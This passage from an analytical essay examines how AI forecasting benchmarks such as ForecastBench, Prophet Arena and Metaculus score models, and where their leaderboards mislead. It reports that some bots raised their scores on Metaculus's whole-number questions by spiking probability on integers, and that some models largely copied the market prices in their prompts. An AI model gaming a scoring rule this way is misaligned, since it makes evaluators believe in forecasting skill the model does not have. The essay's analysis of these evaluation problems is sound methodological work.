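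Metaculus penalises extreme errors less on questions with numerical answers. It rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, so the worst ones never receive a score. Some bots raised their scores on questions with whole-number answers by putting spikes of probability on the integers. As in the influenza challenge, the spikes earned points without any extra knowledge of the outcome. Metaculus converts these whole-number questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

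Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), uses questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Every model receives the same news summaries and market prices. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event and then across events. They exclude forecasts made in the last three hours, when market prices reflect breaking news faster than model forecasts do.

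To measure economic value, they also bet $1 on each question, choosing "yes" if the model's probability is at least the market price and "no" otherwise. A winning bet returns $1 divided by the price, and a losing one returns nothing. If the price is 60%, probabilities of 61% and 99% lead to the same bet. The return is thus a single-threshold rule with the market price as the threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper, and it puts no extra penalty on overconfidence.

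| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

These results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, so newer models are missing. Every model lost money on average, with a return below the break-even value of 1. Grok 4 ranks second of the five models on the Brier score and fourth on returns. Yang and colleagues write that the leading models consistently beat the market on calibration and return, but only two of the five have a higher return than the market's 0.899. The market's return is also an odd baseline, because a forecaster who repeats the market price would always bet on "yes" under the rule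 for breaking ties.

### What copying the market price earns

ForecastBench puts the market price from ten days before the due date in its prompts, so a model can score well by repeating it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, cites this finding in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* and adds that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions.

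Dominus calculated the score for such copying. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, and a forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3. The prompt contained only an older, less accurate price, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 for the due-date price on the questions that had both. Copying the older price would earn 70.9, which Dominus treats as the score for adding nothing.

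Of the 273 systems on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. Some of ForecastBench's own models answered the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. He describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were given, which is slightly unfair because the test uses the more recent due-date price. Some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw.

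High correlation with the market doesn't prove copying, as Dominus acknowledges. A good independent forecaster would also end up near a good market price. The superforecasters saw prices too, and at least one explained a forecast by saying that the market looked about right.

The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because the systems on the main leaderboard have tools and can look up current information. It had already disclosed that seeing prices gives models an advantage, and it publishes a leaderboard that excludes the models that saw them. Dominus proposes showing the copier's score on the main leaderboard as well. This would be easy and would stop readers from mistaking a score of 70 for evidence of forecasting skill.

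### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) disputes the parity claim, mainly because the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, while developers have kept improving their systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, with little chance to update, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions.

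The first objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and the AI systems answered different questions. The comparison therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute tested several scores in simulations, and the adjusted Brier score recovered the true ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.64 for the unadjusted score.

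Even with the adjustment, the published index is not comparable over time. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and their adjusted score has stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because newer questions were harder and C rose.

Before Good Judgment replied, the institute had already listed the ageing baseline among its caveats, said the results fit parity better than AI outperformance, and announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn. Good Judgment doubted that repeating the same design would fix the problem. It also pointed to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, and said that superforecasters had beaten the market in September 2025 by staying at 100% on a cut when the market was in the low 90s. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.006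 if the cut happens. One such success is almost no evidence of skill, and the 100% forecast would have been a catastrophic error if the cut had not happened.

### Why the top model is probably lucky

Benchmarks can unintentionally reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that forecasts the events of 2025 from before the 2024 US presidential election. Many of the answers depend on who wins. An honest forecast averages over both results, while a model that treats one result as certain will score very well or very badly on all the related questions at once.

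Suppose an election is a toss-up between parties A and B. A benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with an 80% chance of "yes" if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins. The table gives the expected Brier scores.

| Model | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assumes A, says 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Assumes B, says 20% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

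The honest model is the best of the three on average, but one of the other two will almost certainly top the leaderboard. The same happens with log-loss. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't change this, because they all depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models behave like this. A leaderboard of many models with different biases can produce the effect without any model doing it on purpose.

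Luck also affects who wins when the questions are unrelated. Wheeler's *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* studied a US government contest to predict which released prisoners would be rearrested. The top four Brier scores in one category were 0.1916, 0.1919, 0.1920 and 0.1922. Wheeler trained two models on 1,000 random splits of the data to see how much such scores vary, and then simulated the contest. The first-place entry won only 43% of the simulations, and the fourth-place entry won 10%.

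The problem grows with the number of entrants. Wheeler's estimates imply that the best of 100 equally good models would beat their average by about 0.0016 through luck alone, nearly three times the gap between his first and fourth places. On a new test, its expected advantage would be zero. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, may have shown this effect in 2026. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

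### Paired tests, bootstraps and fresh questions

An evaluator can remove much of the noise by comparing two models question by question. Hard questions worsen both models' scores, so the difference between the scores varies less than either score does. In Wheeler's experiment, each Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.002, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.9. Their difference had a standard deviation of about 0.0009, against 0.0028 if the models had faced independent tests. The gap of 0.0003 between first and second place is still only a third of 0.0009.

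The paired bootstrap recalculates the difference in scores on many random redraws of the questions, which gives an interval for that difference. Cassi AI and the superforecasters answered different questions, and the institute's bootstrap gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the gap between them. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear about 41% of the time.

A bootstrap is reliable only if its assumption about which cases are independent is correct. In the election example, if A wins and the evaluator resamples individual questions, the model that assumed A would win beats the honest one by about twelve standard errors. The result looks decisive because the bootstrap treats 1,000 consequences of one election as independent evidence. Resampling whole groups of related questions is better, and Metaculus gives related questions lower weights for the same reason.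 Neither method can fix a test in which every question depends on a single event.

With 527 entries, some will beat the market by chance, so Dominus made a further correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among his findings to 5%. After this correction, no entry beat the market. Without it, the superforecasters and Cassi's system did, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus argues that these two results can be read uncorrected because other people had named both entries before his analysis. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in advance. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already leading, largely on the same questions.

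Metaculus avoids this problem by choosing its team of ten bots on one set of questions and comparing them with the professionals on another. In spring 2026, it used 198 questions to choose the team and 99 for the comparison. Luck that helped a bot qualify could not carry over to the comparison, except where questions in the two sets were related.

Paleka and colleagues recommend several test periods for that remaining problem. If each period has its own toss-up event like the election, the model that gambles beats the honest one half the time in a single period, a quarter of the time over two, and only about 5% of the time over ten. Evaluators who test models on past events also have to move the date from which the model forecasts for each period. Otherwise, questions from early 2025 and late 2025 would both depend on the same election, and the two test periods would count as only one.
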